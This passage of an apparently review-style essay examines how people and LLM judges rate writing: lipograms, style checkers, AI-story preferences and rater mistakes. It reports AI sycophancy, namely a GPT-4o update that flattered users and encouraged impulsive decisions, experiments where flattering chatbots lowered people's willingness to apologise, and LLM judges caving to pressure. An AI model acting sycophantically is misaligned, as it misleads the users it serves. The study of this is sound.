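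One of the styles is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". Wright's version never uses it, which leads to some awkward phrases, such as "Saint-Thingy or Saint-You-Know Station". GPT-4's version uses it nine times.

When the labels correctly identified the authors, 12 of 31 participants chose GPT-4's version. When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels, so that GPT-4's text appeared to be Queneau's, 6 of 33 chose it. Across both groups, 18 of 64 participants (28%) chose GPT-4's version, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly range from about 19% to 40%. The result for the correctly labelled group is weak evidence by itself, since 31 coin tosses give 12 or fewer heads 14% of the time.

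The same participants also judged two science-fiction versions of the story, which had no rule that anyone could check by counting, and 37 of the 64 chose GPT-4's version. A general dislike of GPT-4's writing therefore doesn't explain their resistance to its lipogram.

Across all 30 styles in the experiment, participants chose GPT-4's text 47.8% of the time under the correct labels and 61.5% of the time when a false label led them to think a person had written it. For the lipogram, the share instead fell from 39% to 18%. Perhaps participants expected a celebrated author to avoid the forbidden letter. The drop may also be due to chance, because the groups were small.

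Participants had to say which passage better matched the style, and a lipogram's style is defined by its rule against using a certain letter. The experiment therefore shows that many people will reject a text for breaking a rule when they are asked to judge it by that rule. It is much weaker evidence of which passage they would rather read. An editor who sets a word limit may be in much the same position as these participants, but a reader who doesn't know about the limit is not.

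LLM judges behaved differently on the same pair. Across 13 models, they chose GPT-4's lipogram in 11 of 38 runs with the correct labels and in 23 of 36 with the labels swapped. GPT-4o Mini even praised the text for leaving out the letter "e".

### Benchmarks that leave out the hard cases

Collections of texts that follow or ignore instructions contain thousands of pairs, but their makers often have good reasons to remove the pairs that would show this trade-off.

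*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLM judges detect broken instructions. It contains 842 sets of instructions, each with several replies. For most sets, people checked every reply against every constraint. A pair of replies entered the test only if one met all the constraints that the other met and at least one more. All the replies to a given set came from the same model, to keep differences in writing small.

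Annotators then removed pairs they considered ambiguous, including those where the less compliant reply was better in style, format or writing quality. In those pairs, a rater has to choose between good writing and following instructions. Annotators kept 71.2% of the pairs. The 28.8% they removed doesn't show how common this trade-off is, because they also removed pairs for other reasons, such as when both replies broke a constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly.

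The filtering makes sense for testing whether a judge can spot violations, but a benchmark filtered this way can't show how people weigh compliance against good writing. Wen and colleagues' labels record which reply followed more of the instructions, and nobody had to say which reply they would rather receive.

The benchmark results suggest that raters may let violations pass because they can be hard to see. Wen and colleagues tested people on the same task as the LLM judges and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker misses real cases or reports false ones. People scored 0.923 at identifying constraints that a reply had met and 0.744 at identifying those it had broken. Part of that gap arises because only about a quarter of the constraints were broken, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer category. These people also had a list of the constraints, and someone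 who compares two long answers without one probably misses more violations. A vote alone doesn't show whether the rater missed a violation or noticed it and preferred the text anyway.

### How instructions to raters change the result

The instructions given to raters can determine how much a violation counts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 6,400 people to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a collection of more than 40,000 comparisons for training language models. Those who judged conversations in languages other than English received an explicit instruction to penalise replies in the wrong language. A fluent English reply to a question in Korean should therefore lose votes even from an annotator who reads English well. Those who judged code had to consider whether it contained enough comments and followed established conventions.

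Wang and colleagues did not collect the same judgements without these instructions, so the size of the instructions' effect is unknown. They also discarded some of the comparisons that would be most informative about trade-offs. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first reply was much better) to 3 (the second was much better). Wang and colleagues removed a pair if even the three ratings closest to one another spanned more than two points, because they considered it too subjective or thought annotators had overlooked something important. They would remove a pair, for example, if one of three annotators considered a broken instruction serious and gave −2, another gave −1, and the third liked the reply that broke it and gave 1.

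*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Ekphrasis, a test of how well language models invent ideas for images. A judge compares two written plans for an image three times, once each for usefulness, expressiveness and novelty. Each comparison has its own checklist, but the result is a choice between the plans or a tie, not a total of the items each plan satisfies. A plan can therefore meet fewer items and still win if the judge finds its merits greater.

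An LLM judge makes most of these choices, and people check a sample. The models' ranking depended heavily on the question asked. GPT-5.4 came first for usefulness and Kimi K2.6 for novelty. Grok 4.3's plans scored well above average for usefulness, but the same plans scored slightly below average for novelty.

Luo and colleagues also changed the checklist while keeping the plans the same. For novelty, the usual checklist names the clichés that other models produced for the same task, such as an hourglass for time pressure. When they replaced it with a generic one, the LLM judge agreed with the majority of human raters 20.9 percentage points less often, so the change must have altered the judge's verdict on at least a fifth of the pairs.

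## Do readers mind the prose faults that style checkers flag?

A style checker is a program that flags words and constructions typical of AI-generated prose, such as "delve" or a long run of bullets. Unlike word limits or banned letters, its rules don't come from the person making the request. General readers don't seem to mind such prose much, and in several experiments they have rated AI-written stories above human ones. Trained writers are more critical, but many of their objections are to faults that no list of phrases can catch.

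The evidence is indirect because none of these experiments used a style checker on the texts that people judged. It also covers two separate questions, whether a text sounds like AI and whether it is good.

### How a style checker reaches a score

*Slop Guard*, by Eric Tramel, describes building a checker for drafts that an AI agent writes. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. The checker searches for fixed patterns and uses no language model, so it always gives the same text the same score and takes milliseconds to run.

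| Feature | What the program flags |
|---|---|
| Words | about 80, including "delve", "tapestry", "robust" and "moreover" |
| Phrases | about 50, including "it's worth noting" and "let's dive in" |
| Layout | six or more bullets in a row, or repeated paragraphs that open with a bold claim |
| Sentence patterns | lists of three, and contrasts such as "keywords, not questions" |
| Tone | "Certainly!" and vague appeals such as "studies show" |
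| Rhythm | five or more sentences of similar length |
| Punctuation | more than one em dash per 150 words |

Each listed word costs two points and each listed phrase three. The first version simply subtracted the points from 100, and it gave a perfect score to a blog post that Tramel's AI agent had helped to write. A reader then noticed that the post kept repeating a few constructions, including "keywords, not questions" and the clipped verdict "Useful, but incremental." Tramel added rules for both and made repetition expensive:

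weight = 1 + 2.5 × (number of uses − 1)

One contrast has a weight of 1, and three have a weight of 6. The extra weight applies to only a few sentence patterns. The program then adds up the penalties and adjusts for length:

density = penalty points / (number of words / 1,000)

score = 100 × exp(−0.04 × density)

"Robust" is a standard term for a result that holds up under different analyses. If the 150-word drug-trial summary uses it once, the density is 13.3 (two points divided by 0.15) and the score is 59. Tramel advises revising anything below 60 before other people see it. With one use of the word, the 210-word summary scores 68, which calls only for a second look. Tramel calibrated the checker for blog posts, and in a much shorter text a single word can decide the result.

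Tramel calibrated the checker so that seven essays by technical writers, all from before 2020, would score above 80 and the AI-assisted blog post would score about 50. Five of the essays scored 81 or more. One by Peter Norvig scored 63 because it contained three contrasts of the "X, not Y" kind. A 1986 lecture by Richard Hamming scored 39, below the AI-assisted post at 45. An unedited ChatGPT post scored 12. The checker therefore separates one unedited AI text from the human essays, but Tramel developed the rules with these texts in mind and reports no test of whether readers prefer texts that score higher.

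Tramel also ran the checker on 9,000 documents from old American newspapers. Scores were most often between 80 and 100, but a long tail fell well below that. The newspapers predate language models by decades, so people were already using some of these patterns, and a low score doesn't prove that AI wrote a text.

### What copy-editors mark as slop

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) started from human judgements instead of a list of phrases. They asked 19 experts in fields including writing, journalism and linguistics to define slop, and sorted the answers into seven dimensions. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. The articles included human originals, AI versions, and AI versions from models told to avoid the obvious signs. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop overall, then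 highlighted the faulty passages and labelled each with one or more dimensions.

The agreement figures below are corrected for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column lists the kind of text in which each dimension stood out as a predictor of the editors' overall verdict.

| Dimension | Typical fault | Agreement between editors | Predicted "slop" in |
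|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | material that doesn't bear on the topic | 0.24 | news |
| Density | little substance for the length | 0.55 | news |
| Factuality | errors and false quotations | 0.75 | search answers |
| Bias | a missing or unsuitable point of view | 0.73 | news |
| Structure | repetition and templates | 0.15 | search answers |
| Coherence | poor organisation | 0.51 | news |
| Tone | unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 0.24 | news |

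Between 64% and 80% of the editors' highlights overlapped, depending on the pair of editors. That measure counts any overlap and doesn't correct for chance, so long highlights raise it. The editors barely agreed on whether a whole text was slop, with figures between 0.07 and 0.21 on the same scale as the table. One editor's overall verdict is therefore a poor standard for testing a style checker.

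Texts in which editors highlighted more faults were more likely to be labeled slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for search answers. The direction of the link is uncertain because the editors gave their verdict first, and someone who has just called a text slop may look harder for faults in it.

When Shaib and colleagues combined both kinds of text, all seven dimensions predicted the verdict, with relevance, density and tone the strongest predictors. Slop Guard can detect some problems of tone and structure, but not whether a paragraph belongs in the article or a quotation is real. For example, all three editors said a passage about Roman physicians treating gladiators was irrelevant, and its faults had nothing to do with stock phrases. Slop Guard's "density" also differs from the density in the study, because it counts suspect patterns per thousand words and doesn't measure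 how much information the words contain.

More elaborate measures did not solve the problem. Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the overall verdict from features of vocabulary, sentence structure and readability. Their best model used sentence structure alone. Given one text that the editors had called slop and one they had not, it would rank them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

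LLM judges also did badly. With the editors' guide, GPT-5 labelled 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. It identified only 12% of the texts that the editors had labelled as slop.

### Sounding like AI is different from being bad

An AI detector can look like a good judge of writing quality if it is tested only on pairs in which raters preferred a human text to an AI one. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) gathered 4,729 judgements of which of two texts was better written, most of them by experts. They then used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to choose the text in each pair that looked less like AI.

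In one set of comparisons between human and AI texts, the AI detector Pangram picked the experts' favourite every time. Its accuracy was about chance when both texts were by people (47.3% of pairs) or both were chatbot answers (48.4%). A detector works differently from a style checker, but both measure resemblance to AI prose. That resemblance helps predict preferences when people choose a human text over an AI one, but is much less useful for explaining why they prefer one AI text to another.

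### What general readers prefer

In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published three experiments on short stories in *Judgment and Decision Making*. In the first, according to the preprint of *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by a person or by ChatGPT, and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives the number of readers in the published paper as 1,682. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how absorbing they were.

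With so many readers, the averages should be fairly precise. But the experiment used only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Different human stories might have done better. The readers also rated stories individually instead of comparing them, so the figures can't be converted into a win rate.

In the other two experiments, 905 people read a story of each kind and guessed who wrote each one. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, no better than chance overall. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than others, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Dan Holloway, who summarized the research for an association of self-published authors in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, infers that the differences are perceptible but that literary people generally can't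 find them.

Weisberg explains the ratings by saying that AI writing tends to be clearer and easier to process. The AI stories usually had explicit themes, whereas readers of the human stories had to infer the themes from what the characters said and did. The experiments did not test this explanation, which they could have done by, for example, adding an explicit theme to a human story.

A similar explanation may apply to poetry. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* describes an experiment in which readers couldn't distinguish AI poems from those of famous poets and preferred the AI poems. The researchers suggested that people who rarely read poetry find simple AI poems easier to understand, and mistake the difficulty of human poems for a machine's incoherence. One participant complained that a T. S. Eliot poem made no sense and didn't come from someone with feelings. Dorothea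 Lasky, the only living poet in the experiment, was glad that readers had enjoyed the AI poems and didn't care who wrote them.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) got much the same result from an informal blind test of very short stories. The AI's stories scored higher on average than those by professional authors, and an AI story came first. Lawrence warns that the test was not scientifically rigorous.

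Holloway also describes research on more than 14,000 self-published books, which found that those with signs of AI generation sold less well than human-written ones. Buyers may dislike the prose or have learned to avoid it, but it is equally possible that people who generate books with AI have fewer established readers or put less work into selling them. A high rating for a short story supplied by researchers is weak evidence that someone would choose to read a whole book of the same prose.

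### Scientific prose that AI has revised

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) comes closest to linking the features that style checkers flag with readers' judgements. Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 research papers, using prompts that their colleagues and students used in practice, such as "Please polish the following text". The revised passages had longer and more complex words, less varied vocabulary and more commas.

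Twenty researchers in natural language processing, the field the papers came from, then compared 200 originals with their revisions. Two researchers judged each pair. Preferences in the table are on a scale from −2 to 2, where a positive number means the raters preferred the revision. The effect size is the average preference divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

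| Quality | Average preference for the revision | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The researchers favoured the revisions most strongly on clarity, which was an explicit goal of many of the instructions. The result for trustworthiness could be due to chance. Readers still preferred many of the originals, and some consistently found human writing more authentic or trustworthy. Miletić and Falk picked the pairs from those in which the two versions differed most, so lighter edits might have made less difference to readers.

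In interviews afterwards, five of the 20 participants were generally negative about AI writing. They said they had looked for signs such as repetitive vocabulary, sentences of similar length, punctuation and bullet lists, which are close to what Slop Guard counts. So at least some readers know about these patterns and associate them with writing they dislike. But the ratings come from all 20 participants, so it isn't clear whether any of these five preferred the AI text.

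### Where trained writers disagree with other readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, studied whether AI can imitate the style of particular authors. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's summary, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), when the AI had only simple instructions, writing experts thought people wrote the better stories, while many everyday readers preferred the AI's. After the AI was trained on the authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing, for both style and quality.

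The experts disliked the prose that a model produces from simple instructions, and further training removed much of what they disliked, so they were not simply loyal to human authors. Professionals' tastes also differ. One of the authors in Lawrence's test ranked two AI stories at the top without knowing which stories were AI-generated.

Professional writers' edits are a good guide to what they value. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, the faults they correct in AI drafts include clichés, redundancy, purple prose, unnecessary exposition and a lack of subtext. A style checker can search for known clichés, but it can't detect a lack of subtext by matching phrases.

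People who read for the plot and trained writers may disagree most clearly about exposition. Suppose a story ends with the sentence "She understood now that her father had always loved her." Someone reading for the plot may be grateful to have the point stated, while a trained writer may think it spoils the story because the scene had already made it clear. Both notice the same feature but disagree about its value, and Slop Guard would not flag the sentence.

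### A model trained on writers' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tried to capture expert taste without writing rules for it. They trained reward models, which score text so that developers can select a language model's best outputs or train the model further. The training data came from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. Each edited paragraph implies a preference over the original, since the writer presumably thought the edits improved it. Both versions also have a quality score from 1 to 10. The best reward model, which was fairly small, learned both to choose the better of two paragraphs and to predict their scores.

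To test it, the researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Other models, which had learned from the writers' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions: the draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision. Three writers judged each set.

The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. A randomly chosen revision averaged 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Revision alone helped a little, but most of the improvement came from choosing the highest-scoring revision.

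The experts preferred the reward model's selections 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the gap in scores was more than one point. When two versions scored within half a point of each other, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. This rose to 80% when the gap was above three points.

The reward model seems to have learned more than how to recognise human writing. All three versions in the experts' test came from AI, so the model could not succeed there by spotting a human author. It also picked the experts' favourite in 67.3% of pairs in which both texts were by people, where Pangram was at chance. Recognising human writing may still have helped it in other comparisons, because every training pair set raw AI text against a version that a person had edited, and the model scored 99.8% on the comparisons where Pangram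 also excelled.

The reward model, however, predicted chatbot users' votes correctly only 51.0% of the time. No system in the comparison did well on these votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, reached 59.6%. The result doesn't show whether the reward model did poorly because experts and the public want different things, because chatbot answers differ from the literary and non-fiction paragraphs in its training, or because the votes are noisy.

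The LLM judges in the same comparison mostly did worse than the reward model at matching expert judgements. GPT-4o, given no examples, agreed with the experts in just 7.5% of the pairs that Pangram got entirely right, so it nearly always preferred the AI text. General readers sometimes prefer it too, but that doesn't make GPT-4o a substitute for them, since it may have chosen the AI text for quite different reasons.

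Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also used a retrained version of the reward model to study how much of the weakness of AI prose comes from a lack of content. When the writing instructions were about 30 words long, the median scores of different language models ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With detailed instructions of around 180 words, the newest models of early 2025 scored about 7.0, while creative-writing students given the same detail scored 8.6. Better content explained only part of the difference. Some of the remaining gap may come from the retraining, in which the researchers assigned high scores to published human writing.

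### What happens when readers think AI wrote it

An "AI" label can lower a rating even when the text stays the same. To isolate this effect, researchers have to vary the label and the text independently. In their first experiment, Sears and Weisberg told half of the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Readers gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. According to Il Foglio, the difference was about 3%, compared with a 6% difference in quality ratings between the AI and human stories.

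If the two effects add together and a human story labeled "AI" is rated 100, the four combinations have roughly these ratings.

| | Readers think AI wrote it | Readers think a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 100 | 103 |
| AI story | 106 | 109 |

These figures are illustrative, not the experiment's averages for each group. They are consistent with the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) that AI stories got their highest ratings when readers thought a person had written them. They also imply that the AI story would still be rated slightly higher than the human one if both were labeled correctly.

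Justin Berg and colleagues at the University of Michigan also found that readers who believed AI was involved enjoyed the same text less and considered it less authentic. The researchers tried to reduce this label effect by changing a story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration. The university's *Lit bots beware* reports that none of these changes reliably helped.

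The text itself has had a less consistent effect. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which readers marked down any story labeled "AI", whoever had written it. The readers also found the AI's stories less engaging than the human ones, the opposite of the 2026 result. Better models could explain the change, though the stories were different too.

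People don't always avoid text that they rate lower. In an experiment in *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, participants said they preferred human-written stories and gave worse ratings to those labeled "AI", but most were willing to spend as much time and money on the "AI" stories as on the others.

A label can have a larger effect when people must choose between two texts, as the false labels did in Haverals and Martin's comparisons. When the texts are close in quality, even a slight dislike of AI can change the choice, whereas it would lower a rating only a little.

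Raters who compare two chatbot answers usually know that AI wrote both, so labelling them as AI would not favour either. But sounding more like AI than the other answer can still count against one of them. Readers who know AI well are probably the most likely to judge answers this way, since they were better at guessing who had written the stories. They may mark an answer down for using "delve" even where the word does no harm. A style checker could then predict their votes without measuring how good the writing is.

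## When is the rater mistaken?

Raters make a more serious mistake when they miss a fault they can't see without checking than when they mark a text down for using "delve", which is at least on the page. Suppose readers prefer one of two trial summaries because it includes the caveat that nobody over 65 took part, and the caveat turns out to be false. If they wanted an accurate summary, they have chosen the worse text by their own standard, and most would presumably change their vote if they knew.

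Whether a rater is mistaken depends on what the rater wanted, so disagreeing with a rubric is not enough to count as a mistake. The evidence that raters make such mistakes is fairly good when they prefer text with factual errors and more mixed when they prefer flattery, which some people seem to choose knowingly.

### Faults that take effort to find

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, an early test, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models that have long since been replaced. One group of online workers checked each text for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

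Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts.

A refusal to answer is obvious at a glance, whereas checking a fact usually means looking it up. The workers agreed with one another more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which fits this explanation.

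But a small effect on the rating could also mean that raters don't care much about accuracy. The average deduction depends on two things:

average deduction = chance of noticing the error × deduction when noticed

If raters take off two points for a factual error but notice only one in four, the average deduction is half a point. Raters who notice every error and consider each worth half a point produce the same average. Only the first group is mistaken, but the overall ratings don't show which group the raters belong to. The estimated deduction may also be too low, because the workers with the checklist missed some factual errors, which weakens the measured link between errors and ratings.

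### How confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected 1,500 more texts. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, to estimate how many errors the workers missed.

The workers reported too few factual errors overall, especially in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

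Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. If the relationship is roughly linear, differences in assertiveness account for about 46% of the variation in quality ratings (0.68 squared). That doesn't prove that a confident tone caused the higher ratings, since good answers may also come across as more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is better evidence that tone misleads people, although the researchers knew what they were looking for, which weakens it.

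Complex language was a less misleading cue. It also correlated with higher ratings (0.53), but the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex texts. A rater who took technical vocabulary as a sign of accuracy would have been right more often than not in this collection.

### Researchers judging newer models

Expert raters aren't always misled by signs of authority. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed researchers' votes on 12,249 pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. The answers came from 23 models and cited published papers, which the voters could open.

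An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, which suggests that voters did not take a long string of citations as proof of rigour. They favoured answers that drew on a wider range of papers, by 1.8 points, and answers with more content that the competing answer lacked, by 4.2 points. Length had no clear effect, unlike in the votes of ordinary chatbot users.

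In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people with or studying for PhDs also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, an error visible on the page. Hou and colleagues did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results don't show that researchers catch errors that are harder to find.

*Search Arena* (2025), a collection of over 12,000 votes on answers that draw on web searches, assumes only that the winning answer suited the user, not that it was correct. Three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be users' mistakes, but the experts could also have been wrong or wanted something different from the answer.

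Replacing people with LLM judges doesn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues tested four LLM judges, and all of them favoured varied citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, although none could open the cited papers.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Users can read every word of a flattering response and still misjudge its value. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

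According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated evaluations of the update were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so users liked a model that broke the company's written rules, much as readers may prefer a text with a lower rubric score. However, none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy, so the conflict did not appear in any score.

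OpenAI published no figures for how much users preferred the update or how many later regretted following its advice, so its account is better evidence about its testing than about users' mistakes. OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (quoted in Willison, 2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is plausible, since someone who clicks the thumbs-up button has only just read the advice and can't know how it will turn out.

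### Experiments on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on how flattering advice affects people. The 2026 version, published in *Science* under the same title, adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or critical. The table shows the estimated effect of flattery, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

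| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering advice higher, but it made them less willing to apologise or put things right. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

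Whether this makes their ratings mistaken depends on what they wanted. Someone who asked for advice in order to feel better may have got what they wanted. The researchers did not follow participants long enough to learn whether they regretted anything. In the live chats, they also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, in which the participant may well have been right.

The stronger evidence of a mistake is that participants frequently called the flattering version of the chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it was only echoing their views. A person who wants an independent opinion and mistakes their own views repeated back for one has made an error by their own standard. Telling participants that AI had written the reply lowered their rating of it but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

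Another experiment suggests that many people know what they are choosing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference.

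Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Their choice is hard to call a mistake about the quality of the advice, because advice doesn't seem to have been their main reason for it. A developer who took it as a vote for the most useful chatbot would still be misled.

### When approval and benefit come apart

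Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version's final answer was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly flattering version.

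Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk with one of the versions about topics such as the four-day working week. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable.

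The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody in the experiment preferred a wrong answer to a right one. A question like whether to adopt a four-day week has no correct answer that the objective version could have given. Participants may also have disliked that version's manner more than its disagreement with them. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two, although in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment a warm tone did not significantly affect rated quality.

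The objective version didn't help people write noticeably better either. Another 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. On a scale from 0 to 5, the final drafts scored 0.027 points higher after objective feedback than after ordinary feedback, a difference well within the range of chance. An LLM judge marked the drafts, and the emails were simple, so good criticism may have had little room to help.

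*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, found a clearer benefit from help that people liked less. In the study, 297 people each wrote two business briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that asked who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, then offered ways to divide up the work. The others used an ordinary chat window. Nobody had the extra questions for the second brief.

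| First brief | Ordinary assistant | Assistant with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 16.4 minutes | 27.8 minutes |
| Reported mental load, from 1 to 10 | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 45.6% | 64.6% |

An LLM judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, and those written with the questions averaged only 0.089 points higher. When people marked 107 of the briefs on the same criteria, the gain was larger, at 0.440 points. The advantage persisted in the second brief, at 0.070 points from the LLM judge and 0.433 from the people. Yet the participants who had answered the questions rated the AI 0.342 points less helpful on a five-point scale.

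The people who marked the briefs saw them with their original formatting. The briefs written with the questions had more headings, which may explain part of the larger gain. The recall figures cover only the half of participants who returned for the follow-up.

The low helpfulness ratings are understandable, because the writers had spent 11 more minutes on the task and could not see the brief they would have written without the questions. If they counted the extra time and effort against the assistant, they may have been right that it was less helpful to them. They would be mistaken only if they thought it had made their brief worse, and Kewenig and colleagues did not ask them that.

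### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings reflect no preference, whereas the discussion so far assumes that raters have one to get wrong. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion only when asked, and base it on whatever comes to mind first.

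In one dataset of chatbot ratings, the same person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It is hard to see how any settled view of the greeting could produce all three ratings. In another case, a rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. But that answer could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have had a different one of these considerations in mind each time.

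Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. All 44 cases were already inconsistent, so these counts don't show how common the problem is overall. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, 70.8% of ratings for equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

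Collecting more votes averages out the noise in unstable ratings only if the errors go in both directions. In the harm ratings they did not. The less consistent raters also gave scores about 13 points lower, and leaving those raters out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

Another reply is that an unstable preference can still be real. A reader who would choose B on three days out of four has a weak preference for B, and it is reasonable to count it as one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that depend on which legitimate consideration comes to mind. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument applies mainly to close or value-laden comparisons, and it is consistent with chatbot users reversing some of their own choices within three days.

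Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold on to a choice they have just made. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on the next page. In 200 cases, that page secretly showed the rejected answer as if they had picked it. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps.

Some participants then defended the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the "morning star". The rejected answer swapped in for it wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

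The experiment shows that raters can invent reasons after making a choice, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the choice was sound. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The swap tests whether people remember two unfamiliar texts and are willing to question what they see on the screen, and someone can forget the details of a choice made for good reasons. Some of the participants' explanations still fitted the answer they had originally chosen.

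Wu also falsely told fifteen LLM judges that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this, which is unsurprising because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When Wu instead stated their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical judge did so 91% of the time.

### The halo effect in rubric scores

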